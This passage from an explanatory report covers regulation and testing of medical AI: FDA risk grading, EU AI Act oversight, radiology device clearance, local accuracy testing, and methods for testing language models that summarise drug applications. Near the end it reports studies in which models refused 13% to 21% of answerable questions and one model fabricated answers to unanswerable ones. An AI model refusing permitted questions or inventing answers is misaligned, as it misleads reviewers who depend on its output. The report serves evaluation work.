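The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift.

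Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues through every update and catches failures nobody predicted. It also says the change would save companies money, and companies like its own clients would benefit.

Patients who use the device before monitoring finds a fault bear the risk. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses, patients use it 50,000 times a month, and clinicians check 200 random answers a month. On average, the clinicians would take five months to see their first dangerous answer, and by then about 250 patients would have received one. A 500-patient study before sale would probably have missed the problem too, with about a 60% chance of containing no dangerous answers. Innolitics is therefore right that a small study offers weak assurance, but so does a small monitoring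 sample. Relying more on monitoring makes sense only if the monitoring is large or aimed at the riskiest answers, and if someone can withdraw the device quickly.

It also requires makers to accept firm monitoring duties. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements in its response to an earlier FDA request for comments. The group wanted the agency to rely on existing quality rules and adjust monitoring to risk.

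#### Responses to the paper

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise grade similar devices differently. It also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is considering this because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. The Chamber replies that a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. This is a good objection to an automatic rule, but it doesn't help with a conversation that starts with general information and ends in advice about a dose.

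*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold the makers of these devices responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. Answers may take years, since the agency published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents came several years later.

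### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grades AI systems by risk. It classes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. That covers most software that interprets medical images. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, build in logging, and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity.

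Article 14 of the act also requires human oversight. Makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The act requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to confirm every output of a medical device. A screening programme could therefore argue that it oversees autonomous triage by auditing samples and keeping the power to switch the software off, even though no radiologist reads the scans that the AI reports as normal.

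The timetable is less settled than the duties. As passed in 2024, the act applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2, 2028. Hospitals should check the amended text before writing either date into a contract.

### Grading three uses

Three uses that someone might loosely call "AI assistance" get very different grades under the FDA's matrix. The ratings below apply the matrix by analogy, since the FDA has not graded these uses.

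| | Finding past guidance | Summarising adverse events | Reporting a mammogram as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which earlier FDA guidance applies to this trial? | Does this drug cause serious harm? | Can this woman return to routine screening? |
| Other evidence | The reviewer reads each document found | The patient data, if the reviewer opens them | None |
| Influence | Low | Low to high | High |
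| Consequence | Usually low | High | High |
| Model risk | Low | Medium to high | High |

The first grade applies only when the reviewer uses the model to find documents. If the model finds nothing and the reviewer concludes that no guidance exists, the reviewer has no document to check and is relying on the model alone. A sensible context of use would therefore require a second search before anyone relies on an empty result.

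Adverse events are harms that patients experience during a trial, whether or not the drug caused them. A summary of these events has low influence if a statistician separately counts them in the patient data and the reviewer compares the two. This resembles the vial example, so the risk is medium. If the reviewer reads only the summary, its influence is high and the case resembles Drug A.

Busy reviewers may skip the data, so a manager should grade the risk according to how staff will use the summary when they are short of time. If the manager wants the lower grade, the system should record whether the reviewer opened the data.

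The mammogram case is easier to grade because the software acts alone. The consequence rating is based on the harm that could follow a wrong decision. A woman who has cancer but is told that her scan is normal may go untreated until symptoms appear or the next screen finds it. The software's maker might argue that the consequence is modest because fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, but that figure does not change the harm to a woman whose cancer is missed.

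### Who checks the regulator's own grade

Before the mammography software can be sold, an outside body has to assess it in Europe, and the FDA has to assess it in the United States. No comparable outsider has to approve the tool that summarises adverse events for a drug reviewer. It isn't a medical device, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a patient. It's also not clear that the EU AI Act would treat the same tool as high-risk if the EMA used it. Outside regulated products, the act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits, but not drug review.

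The FDA's drug guidance doesn't cover the tool either. It addresses sponsors and other interested parties rather than the agency itself, and it excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies" such as internal workflows, as long as the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Even if the guidance applied to the agency, the tool wouldn't clearly qualify for that exclusion, because a summary that omits a death could well affect patient safety.

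Oddly, the guidance covers a company's use of AI to identify and evaluate reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, but not an FDA reviewer's use of AI to summarise the same reports.

The closest equivalent for the FDA's own tools is M-25-21, a memo on federal use of AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or civil rights. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. The memo gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. It also required agencies to publish compliance plans. The FDA is covered by the plan of its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services.

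Approving a drug affects health, so the summarising tool's classification depends on whether its summary is the "principal basis" for the decision. The FDA can argue that the reviewer's judgement is the basis and the summary only an aid. That is true if the reviewer checks the data, but doubtful otherwise. The memo leaves the first classification to the agency, which has an interest in choosing the one with lighter requirements. A sponsor has a similar interest when it grades its own model, but FDA staff can challenge the sponsor's grade.

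The drug centre's AI Council is responsible for helping the centre meet federal AI requirements. According to the FDA, the council is also supposed to help expand appropriate use of AI there, so the same body promotes the tools and oversees them.

Congress may add to these rules, but perhaps not on this point. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that a Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would direct the health department to use more AI internally and issue guidance that protects patients' privacy and security. Privacy guidance wouldn't help a reviewer judge whether a summary is accurate enough to rely on.

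The FDA could do much of this without a new law by applying its own seven steps to Elsa. It would have to write a separate context of use for each task, since finding a document and summarising deaths in a trial carry different risks. If it published its risk grades, sponsors and outside scientists could challenge them, much as FDA staff can challenge a sponsor's grades.

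## Choosing a radiology model: what clearance shows and what the hospital must test

An outside body assesses an image model before a hospital buys it, but it examines the maker's evidence, which may come from patients and scanners unlike the hospital's own. Before relying on the model, the hospital has to find out how good that evidence is and test what it doesn't cover.

### Routes to the US market

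Most imaging AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A company with software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays would typically run it on past X-rays with known diagnoses and compare its accuracy with the predicate's. The company would not have to show that patients do better when hospitals use the software.

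If no suitable predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA then judges the device on its own evidence and creates a category for it, and later makers can use it as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires independent clinical evidence. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reports that of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval. Time is one reason 510(k) is so much more common. In the second quarter of 2026, the median traditional 510(k) took 170.5 days, while the two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

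The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026. Radiology devices made up 76% of the list at the end of 2025, and 135 of the 181 devices added with decision dates in the first half of 2026. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, since the FDA builds the list mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive.

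Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that comparison with a predicate can pass gaps in evidence down a chain of devices, since the predicate may itself have had little clinical testing. Performance could also decline along the chain. If each new product were 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and the FDA accepted each difference as too small to matter, the fifth product would be 8 points less sensitive than the first. Newer models may be better than their predicates, but a buyer can't infer that from the clearance.

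### Updates approved in advance

A maker may want to retrain its model after the FDA has cleared it. Significant changes ordinarily need another 510(k), but some qualify for a shorter version, which took a median of 29 days in the same quarter of 2026.

Final FDA guidance issued in December 2024 describes another option, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what effect it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its model on images from another brand of scanner if accuracy on a fixed set of test cases stays above a stated level. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

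These plans save makers time and may bring improvements to patients sooner, but they also mean that the version a hospital tested may not be the one it is using a year later. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, describes an update to one company's breast-screening model. The share of women the model would have recalled changed so much that users had to reset the threshold. The statement advises hospitals to repeat their local tests whenever the software or the scanners change. A hospital should therefore ask whether the product has a change plan, and require in the contract that the maker give notice before each update.

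### The European CE mark

In Europe the maker needs a CE mark. For most software that interprets images, a private assessor called a notified body examines the maker's technical and clinical file, so no single agency has the FDA's role.

A CE mark or an FDA clearance indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it works equally well in every group of patients (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*). Neither system requires the maker to publish its evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

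American buyers can read the FDA's summary of each device. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark. Researchers have assembled an independent list, the Health AI Register, which links products to published studies. Sivakumar and colleagues report that approvals of radiology AI have fallen in the European Union as its rules have changed, while peer-reviewed studies of clinical outcomes have increased. Stricter rules or a maturing market may explain both trends. An American hospital considering a product also sold in Europe should look for European studies of it.

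### What the public evidence contains

Several research teams have checked what testing the FDA's public documents describe. Sivakumar and colleagues read the summaries of 717 radiology devices. The other studies covered every specialty, though about three quarters of the devices were in radiology. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of 1,357 devices, of which 1,059 were in radiology. In the table, prospective testing means that researchers planned the study before collecting the cases.

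| What the public documents describe | Devices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing of any kind | 208 of 717 (29%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Testing with a human user | 56 of 717 (8%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Prospective testing | 33 of 717 (5%) | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Location of the test sites | 127 of 691 (18%) | *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* |
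| Data by sex | 145 of 903 (16%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| Data by age group | 117 of 903 (13%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| A registered trial (radiology only) | 3 of 1,059 (0.3%) | Abulibdeh and colleagues |

The figure for human users is the most worrying one for a hospital, because nearly all of these products work alongside a radiologist.

The tests were also fairly small. Where the documents gave the number of sites, the median was four, and the median sample was 300. Among 300 ordinary patients, a disease with 1% prevalence would affect three. Makers compensate by adding diseased cases, which makes the sensitivity estimate more precise but leaves the buyer with little idea of how often an alarm will be correct.

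The trial figure should be read with more caution. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would usually have missed a trial that began after clearance. They also found that only three of the 1,357 devices had trials measuring outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. It's reasonable to expect such trials for software that changes who gets treated, but much less so for software that sharpens an image or outlines an organ, and the most common FDA product codes for radiology AI cover image management and processing.

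#### Results by patient group

Published studies are a second source of evidence. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 of them, covering 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients in each group and the product's results for each group. Studies funded by the product's maker were about as likely as others to report results by group.

Overall sensitivity can hide a large difference between groups. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Among 100 diseased patients, 47 of them women, the model would miss 16. If all 16 were women, it would have found 31 of the 47, a sensitivity of 66%. The lowest possible sensitivity in a group is 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if that is negative, where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the diseased patients. For this product,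 the minimum is zero for a group that makes up 14% of the diseased patients.

These are worst cases, and the calculation is not evidence that this product performs badly in women. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review, describes several imaging systems that performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. Performance can also vary by scanner. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products approved in Japan, three of which came with results for different scanner brands. One of the three, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon's, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the brand.

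### The FDA's reply

The FDA's main answer is that outsiders see only part of the file, because its public summaries leave out most of the information that a company may submit. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that the agency also says it reviewed the safety and effectiveness of every device on the list, including whether the people studied were diverse enough for the intended use. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of public evidence doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight.

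The percentages in the table are therefore best read as minimum figures for how much testing makers did, but they're a good guide to how much a buyer can check. A hospital can ask the maker for unpublished results, and a maker with good results has good reason to share them.

### Proposals to loosen or tighten clearance

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA to let companies that already have a 510(k) for certain detection, diagnosis or triage software expand what the software does without applying again, as long as they carry out studies after sale. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*, the company argues that delays and costs keep Americans from getting tools that patients in Europe and Asia already have. According to the petition, as summarised in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S.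 FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, makers often seek US clearance for only a narrow part of what their product can do.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. RSNA, a large society of radiologists, acknowledged that the petition described real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology set out conditions in case the FDA went ahead, including qualified users and mandatory participation in independent registries (AuntMinnie, *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*).

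The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on April 1, 2026. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that a company's success with one product doesn't establish that it will test the next one properly. The agency had looked at several years of clearances in one category of detection and diagnosis software. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies had cleared similar products before. Some of those problems may have been missing details rather than bad software, but the holds are the best evidence available that review before sale catches problems.

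The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA disagreed, giving the example that a radiologist looking at a flagged mammogram often can't tell whether the flag is right until the woman has had a biopsy. The same objection applies to any hospital that plans to skip local testing and rely on its radiologists to notice errors as they work. The FDA recommended change control plans for companies that want to update products faster.

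Abulibdeh's team proposes requiring makers of all moderate- and high-risk AI devices to register a prospective trial before clearance, and wants insurers to pay more readily for tools with proven benefits, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. A trial for every device would be excessive, because the FDA authorised more than 300 in 2025 and many of them only process images. Linking payment to benefit seems more practical, because it would push companies to run trials of the products they say improve care. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on testing generative devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards.

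### Before signing a contract

Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to start with a problem they actually have, and to estimate how many patients a tool would affect and how much it would help each one. They warn that the licence is typically only a small part of the cost, which also includes legal work, connecting the tool to the hospital's other systems, staff training and monitoring.

Many hospitals send the model's results only to the system that stores and displays images, where the radiologist usually can't correct them. This arrangement also shows the results to other doctors who may not know how accurate the model is, and research has linked it to more automation bias.

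In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who worked on the 2026 audit of 1,357 devices, suggests asking the seller for the trial's registration number and main outcome, whether the patients in the maker's tests resemble the hospital's own, and which patients the tests excluded.

The societies' statement advises hospitals to ask, for each kind of error, how often it will happen, whether anyone will notice it, whether they will correct it, and what harm will follow if they don't. For example, software that predicts future heart disease could do more harm than software that outlines the liver, even if it makes fewer errors. A radiologist will see at a glance that an outline is in the wrong place, but has no way to see that a prediction is wrong, and neither does anyone else.

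### Testing on local patients

A model can do much worse in a hospital than its reputation suggests. The best-known example in the 2026 audit by Abulibdeh and colleagues is the Epic Sepsis Model, which analyses health records rather than images to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on a hospital's patients, it missed 67% of those who had sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of everyone admitted. If 7 in every 100 patients had sepsis, only about one alert in eight would have been right. Image models depend on different data, so these figures are a poor guide to how badly they might fail, but they face the same risk when the patients or equipment change.

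Brady and colleagues set out a five-step local check:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on local scans, especially the share of its alarms that are right.
2. Calculate how many additional cases it could add to those the radiologists found.
3. Collect "WOW" cases, in which it would have made an impressive difference.
4. Sort its errors into types, so that radiologists know what to expect.
5. Decide whether to use it.

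For step 2, suppose that radiologists reported 90 collapsed lungs and the model flagged five more that were later confirmed. The possible gain is 5 in 90, or about 6%. This check is quick and doesn't require connecting the model to live patient care. It is weakest at step 3, because a committee may remember a few striking finds and overlook hundreds of false alarms, especially if nobody decided beforehand what would count as failure.

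The following example of a stricter test uses a hypothetical hospital that wants software to find pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) on chest X-rays.

**The hospital fixes the use, the threshold and the pass marks.** It writes down that the software will move suspected cases to the top of the queue, for adults only, and that a radiologist will still read every X-ray. It agrees the threshold with the maker. If it wants to set a new threshold from local data, it needs separate cases for testing, because a threshold will look good on the cases used to choose it. The hospital also sets its pass marks before anyone sees a result, because people who have spent months preparing to introduce a product can find reasons to accept almost any figure afterwards. It might require the software to find at least 85% of cases and raise no more than ten false alarms a day.

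The hospital should test the model on consecutive cases, meaning every eligible X-ray from a set period, including blurred ones and those of patients with pacemakers or old surgery. Someone who picks the cases by hand will tend to choose clear examples, which will make the model look better than it is.

To establish the true diagnosis, two experienced radiologists who can't see the model's answer should review the image and any later CT scan, with a third to settle disagreements. The original radiology report isn't enough by itself, because if the model finds a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed, the correct alarm will be counted as false.

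They can't do this for thousands of X-rays, so they might review everything that either the model or the original radiologist flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. Even if reviewers find nothing wrong in a random 500 of 8,900 unflagged X-rays, there could still be about 50 missed cases among the 8,900. Searching patients' records for a pneumothorax diagnosed in the following days is a useful extra check.

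**Shadow deployment.** The software next analyses live X-rays, but staff don't see its results. This can reveal failures that a test on stored images can't, such as X-rays that never reach the software or results that arrive too late to matter. Brady and colleagues note that the labels attached to scans are often incomplete or inconsistent, so it is hard to send the right images to the right model. If 5% of X-rays never reach a model with 90% sensitivity, it will find only 85.5% of cases.

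The hospital has to decide in advance who will review disagreements between the model and the radiologist, and how soon. If the silent model finds a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, the patient needs treatment that day. A silent test also can't show how radiologists will behave once they see the alarms, so the hospital needs a trial in real use to find that out.

The hospital should break down the results by sex, age, department and scanner, and by ethnicity if it records it. Most of these groups will contain too few patients with the disease to give a reliable percentage of cases the model misses, so for those groups someone should look at each missed case individually. Even four misses are worth investigating if they all came from the same portable X-ray machine.

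### How often an alarm is right

As in breast screening, most alarms may be false where the disease is rare, so a hospital should work out the share before buying. The table follows a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity through 10,000 scans:

| | Half diseased | 5% diseased | 1% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 450 | 90 |
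| False alarms | 500 | 950 | 990 |
| Cases missed | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 32% | 8% |

The first column resembles a manufacturer's test set with many added positive cases, and the last resembles an ordinary clinic. In the clinic, the model raises 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are correct. A radiologist will therefore see 11 false alarms for each real one and may well start ignoring the alarms.

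One remedy is to use the model only where the disease is more common. Brady and colleagues suggest running pneumothorax software only on the X-rays of inpatients, who have the condition more often than outpatients. If that raised prevalence from 1% to 5%, nearly a third of the alarms would be correct. But the model would no longer help outpatients, in whom radiologists may be less likely to expect a pneumothorax.

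The other remedy is a higher threshold. Suppose this lowered sensitivity to 80% and raised specificity to 98%. At 1% prevalence, the model would then raise 278 alarms, of which 80 (29%) would be correct. It would also miss 20 cases rather than 10. Whether that's acceptable depends on what happens to the patients it misses. If a radiologist reads their X-rays an hour later anyway, having fewer false alarms may be worth the extra misses.

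### How many cases a test needs

A low prevalence also makes sensitivity hard to measure, because only diseased patients count towards it. A standard formula gives the number of diseased cases needed:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

S is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error in either direction, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 139. Walston and colleagues get the same number with a related formula for tuberculosis on chest X-rays.

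At 1% prevalence, a hospital would need about 13,900 consecutive scans to collect 139 diseased cases. That would take more than four months at 100 scans a day. To measure sensitivity equally well in men and women, the hospital would need 139 cases from each sex, or about 27,800 scans. By the tuberculosis calculation, 14 of 21 sets of patients in published studies may have been too small to compare the sexes.

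Smaller tests leave a lot of doubt. If a hospital tested the model on 20 diseased cases and it found 18, the measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### What a small hospital can do instead

The societies concede in their statement that a full local test may not be feasible everywhere. As a minimum, they ask hospitals to compare their own scanners, scanning methods, patients and disease prevalence with those in the maker's tests. If they are similar, the hospital can have some confidence in the published figures. If they are very different, for instance if the maker tested the model only on adults and the hospital treats children, the hospital should proceed with great caution or not at all. This comparison takes little work, but it depends on the maker disclosing which patients were in its tests, and judging by the audits, many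 makers don't do so publicly.

A small hospital can measure false alarms much more easily than missed cases, because almost every patient lacks the condition the software looks for. With 1,000 consecutive scans, it can estimate a specificity of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. At 100 scans a day, collecting them takes ten days. The hospital can also use these scans to check whether the software fails to process some of them.

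To estimate sensitivity, the hospital can search several years of its archive for diseased cases. If it accepts a margin of error of 10 percentage points, it needs only 35 cases. The estimate will probably be too high, because the search finds only cases that a radiologist recognised at the time, and those are likely to be the easier ones. Older images may also come from scanners that the hospital has since replaced.

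Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by pooling their tests. At 1% prevalence, ten hospitals that each contributed 1,390 consecutive scans would together have about 139 diseased cases. They would have to test the same version of the software at the same threshold and agree on how to establish the true diagnosis. Brady and colleagues favour shared registries for monitoring software after it is introduced, and say that a continuous monitoring system would be too expensive for most institutions to build on their own. In 2024 such registries were still at the pilot stage.

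However, a pooled result is an average, and the formula for patient groups also applies to hospitals. If the overall sensitivity is 90% and one hospital contributed a tenth of the diseased cases, every miss could have happened there, and its own sensitivity could be zero. The partners should therefore share results case by case. At 90% sensitivity, a hospital testing the model on 14 diseased patients should expect one or two misses. Five or more would happen by chance in only about one in 100 such tests, so a hospital with that many should hold off on using the model and look for a cause.

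A hospital that can't join a pool could limit the model to reordering the queue while radiologists read every scan. A case the model missed would wait longer than it should, but a radiologist could still find it.

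## Testing a language model before drug reviewers use it

A drug regulator has no test file from the maker of the language model its reviewers use, so it has to test the model itself. According to Skadden, FDA officials said in May 2026 that they check models' outputs against the agency's own datasets with an automated system called REN Bench. Skadden's account includes no error rates. A regulator's best test material is the archive of applications it has already decided, because staff know what the reviewers found and often what happened to patients afterwards.

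### Setting up the test

The regulator first picks one task and writes down its context of use. It might test whether a model can summarise the adverse events in a drug's trials, compare a proposed label with an existing one, or check a trial protocol against guidance.

The test should also cover extracting results, which is harder than extracting background details. *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* (Challener and O’Horo, 2026) criticises a study that reported 100% accuracy in extracting data from research papers. The model only had to fill in fields such as time, place and theme, all of which appear in a paper's abstract and none of which was a numerical result. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which covered 36 studies, GPT-4o extracted 82% of background items without error but only 64%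 of outcome data.

The regulator should test the model on consecutive applications from a set period, including ones the regulator has refused and ones with very long files. Length matters because models answered questions about drug labels less accurately as the labels got longer in *FDARxBench*, a question set built with FDA staff (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Whoever writes the prompt, the model's instructions, should practise on documents outside the test. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, which tested a drafting tool on two past applications to begin human trials. They tuned the prompts on five study reports from each application and left those reports out of the scoring.

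For each application, the model writes one summary and a drug reviewer writes another in the time the job normally allows. Specialists then score both without knowing who wrote which. Testers need the human version to tell whether a 3% error rate, for example, is worse than current practice. Hiding who wrote each summary may be difficult, because the AI drafts that Eser's team tested were three to five times too long and often had recognisable AI phrasing. Testers can set a length limit and use one format for both versions. They can also ask the specialists to guess the author of each summary, because the scoring wasn't really blind if they usually guess right.

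The original review could serve as the answer key, but it may contain mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes from public datasets with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Drug reviews get far more scrutiny than consultation notes, but it's still safer for two specialists to build the key from the trial data, listing every fact the summary must contain before they see any summary. They can then use the original review to catch anything they missed.

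### Keeping the answers away from the model

The FDA publishes its reviews of many approved drugs, so if a model was trained on web text, its training data may include the review that the test is based on. The model would then do better on the test than on a new application.

A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the document it was given, so one check is to ask the same questions without the document. Xiong and colleagues did this with ten models, which on average correctly answered 22% of questions about one section of a label and 34% of those that combined two sections. GPT-5.1 did better on the two-section questions without the label (52%) than with it (46%). Memory, lucky guesses and imperfect scoring could all contribute to that result.

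A regulator can largely avoid the problem by testing on applications that it never made public, or that it decided after the model's training data ended. It can also change a few numbers in a copy of the file. If the true count of liver injuries was 14 and the altered table has 19, a model that outputs 14 is reproducing its training data instead of using the table.

A model with access to the agency's application files could also find the finished review and copy it. Testers have to block access to that review and to any later document that quotes it.

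### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example in a safety summary | How a tester finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Cites a study that isn't in the application | Looks up every citation |
| Misstated number | Reports 12 deaths when there were 21 | Recounts from the patient data |
| Omitted safety signal | Leaves out three cases of liver failure | Compares the summary with the list of required facts |
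| Wrong inference | Attributes a rash to the drug when it began before the first dose | Judges whether the data support the conclusion |

Eser's team found several errors in the AI drafts. The tool gave an onset time of 11 hours instead of 7 and described a relationship between dose and response where none existed.

Scorers disagree most about which inferences are wrong, because some are legitimate. If every patient in a trial took insulin, a summary that calls them diabetic makes a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues for separating such medical inferences from fabrication. A tester who counts every unstated conclusion as a fabrication will get a much higher error rate for the same summaries than one who doesn't.

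In Proestel, Jeng and colleagues' *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (2025), three clinicians scored a model's answers with only moderate agreement (0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Specialists therefore need written scoring rules and some practice with them. At least two people should score each statement, and a third should settle disagreements.

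### Why omissions are hardest to see

Because an omission leaves no statement to check, testers depend on their list of required facts.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians flagged 5 fabrications and 46 omissions, or about one omission for every three summaries. In their own study, Lin and colleagues trained software on thousands of past hospital summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include. The software then pointed out likely omissions in 25 AI summaries, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. The two studies used different summaries and counted differently, but the size of the difference suggests that people overlook many omissions unless they are shown where to look. A regulator with decades of past reviews could train similar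 software on them.

A second language model is a poor check for missing facts. Fox, of the AI evaluation company Composo, and his colleagues started with accurate notes of medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each, with a fact removed, added or altered. Eight differently designed AI judges then scored the notes. They scored the flawed copy lower than the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

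The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the two best methods caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Software can help specialists find gaps but can't yet replace the specialists' own list.

### What retrieval does and doesn't fix

Giving a model the relevant documents reduces fabrication, but retrieval adds new ways to fail. An FDA employee who worked mainly from uploaded files told RAPS (2025) that this was probably why Elsa made fewer errors for them than for colleagues.

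Proestel and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, connected GPT-4 Turbo to 711 guidance documents and asked it 112 questions. It gave 15 wrong or irrelevant answers. In eight cases the search had found the wrong document or passage, and in three the software had misread a table. Three other answers were confusingly worded, and one was fabricated. A team that measured only fabrication would have reported an error rate below 1%, although 13% of the answers were wrong or irrelevant.

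Xiong's team measured the effect of searching on accuracy in another way. GPT-5.2 answered 82% of single-section questions correctly when the researchers gave it the right passage, but 54% when they gave it the whole label.

Having the right source doesn't prevent unsupported claims either. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, gave three models the registry records of 200 trials and told them to use nothing else. Unsupported claims were still the worst problem in the summaries scored by hand. Adding related research abstracts improved an automated measure of faithfulness by about one percentage point. Because a single person scored just 51 of the outputs, the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

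Testers should also ask questions whose answers aren't in the documents. When Xiong and colleagues did this, Claude Opus made up an answer 23% of the time. The other nine models made one up at most 4% of the time, but they also refused to answer 13% to 21% of single-section questions whose answers were in the label. A reviewer could wrongly take such a refusal to mean that the application contains nothing on the subject.

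### What published tests have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on tasks close to a drug reviewer's. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* had models extract facts from the FDA's own reviews of antibiotics. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) tested protocol checking. Two other studies used reports from the FDA's database of adverse events. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge how likely it was that each drug had caused the event, and *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had them identify which drug was the most likely cause.

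| Task | Study | Sample | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
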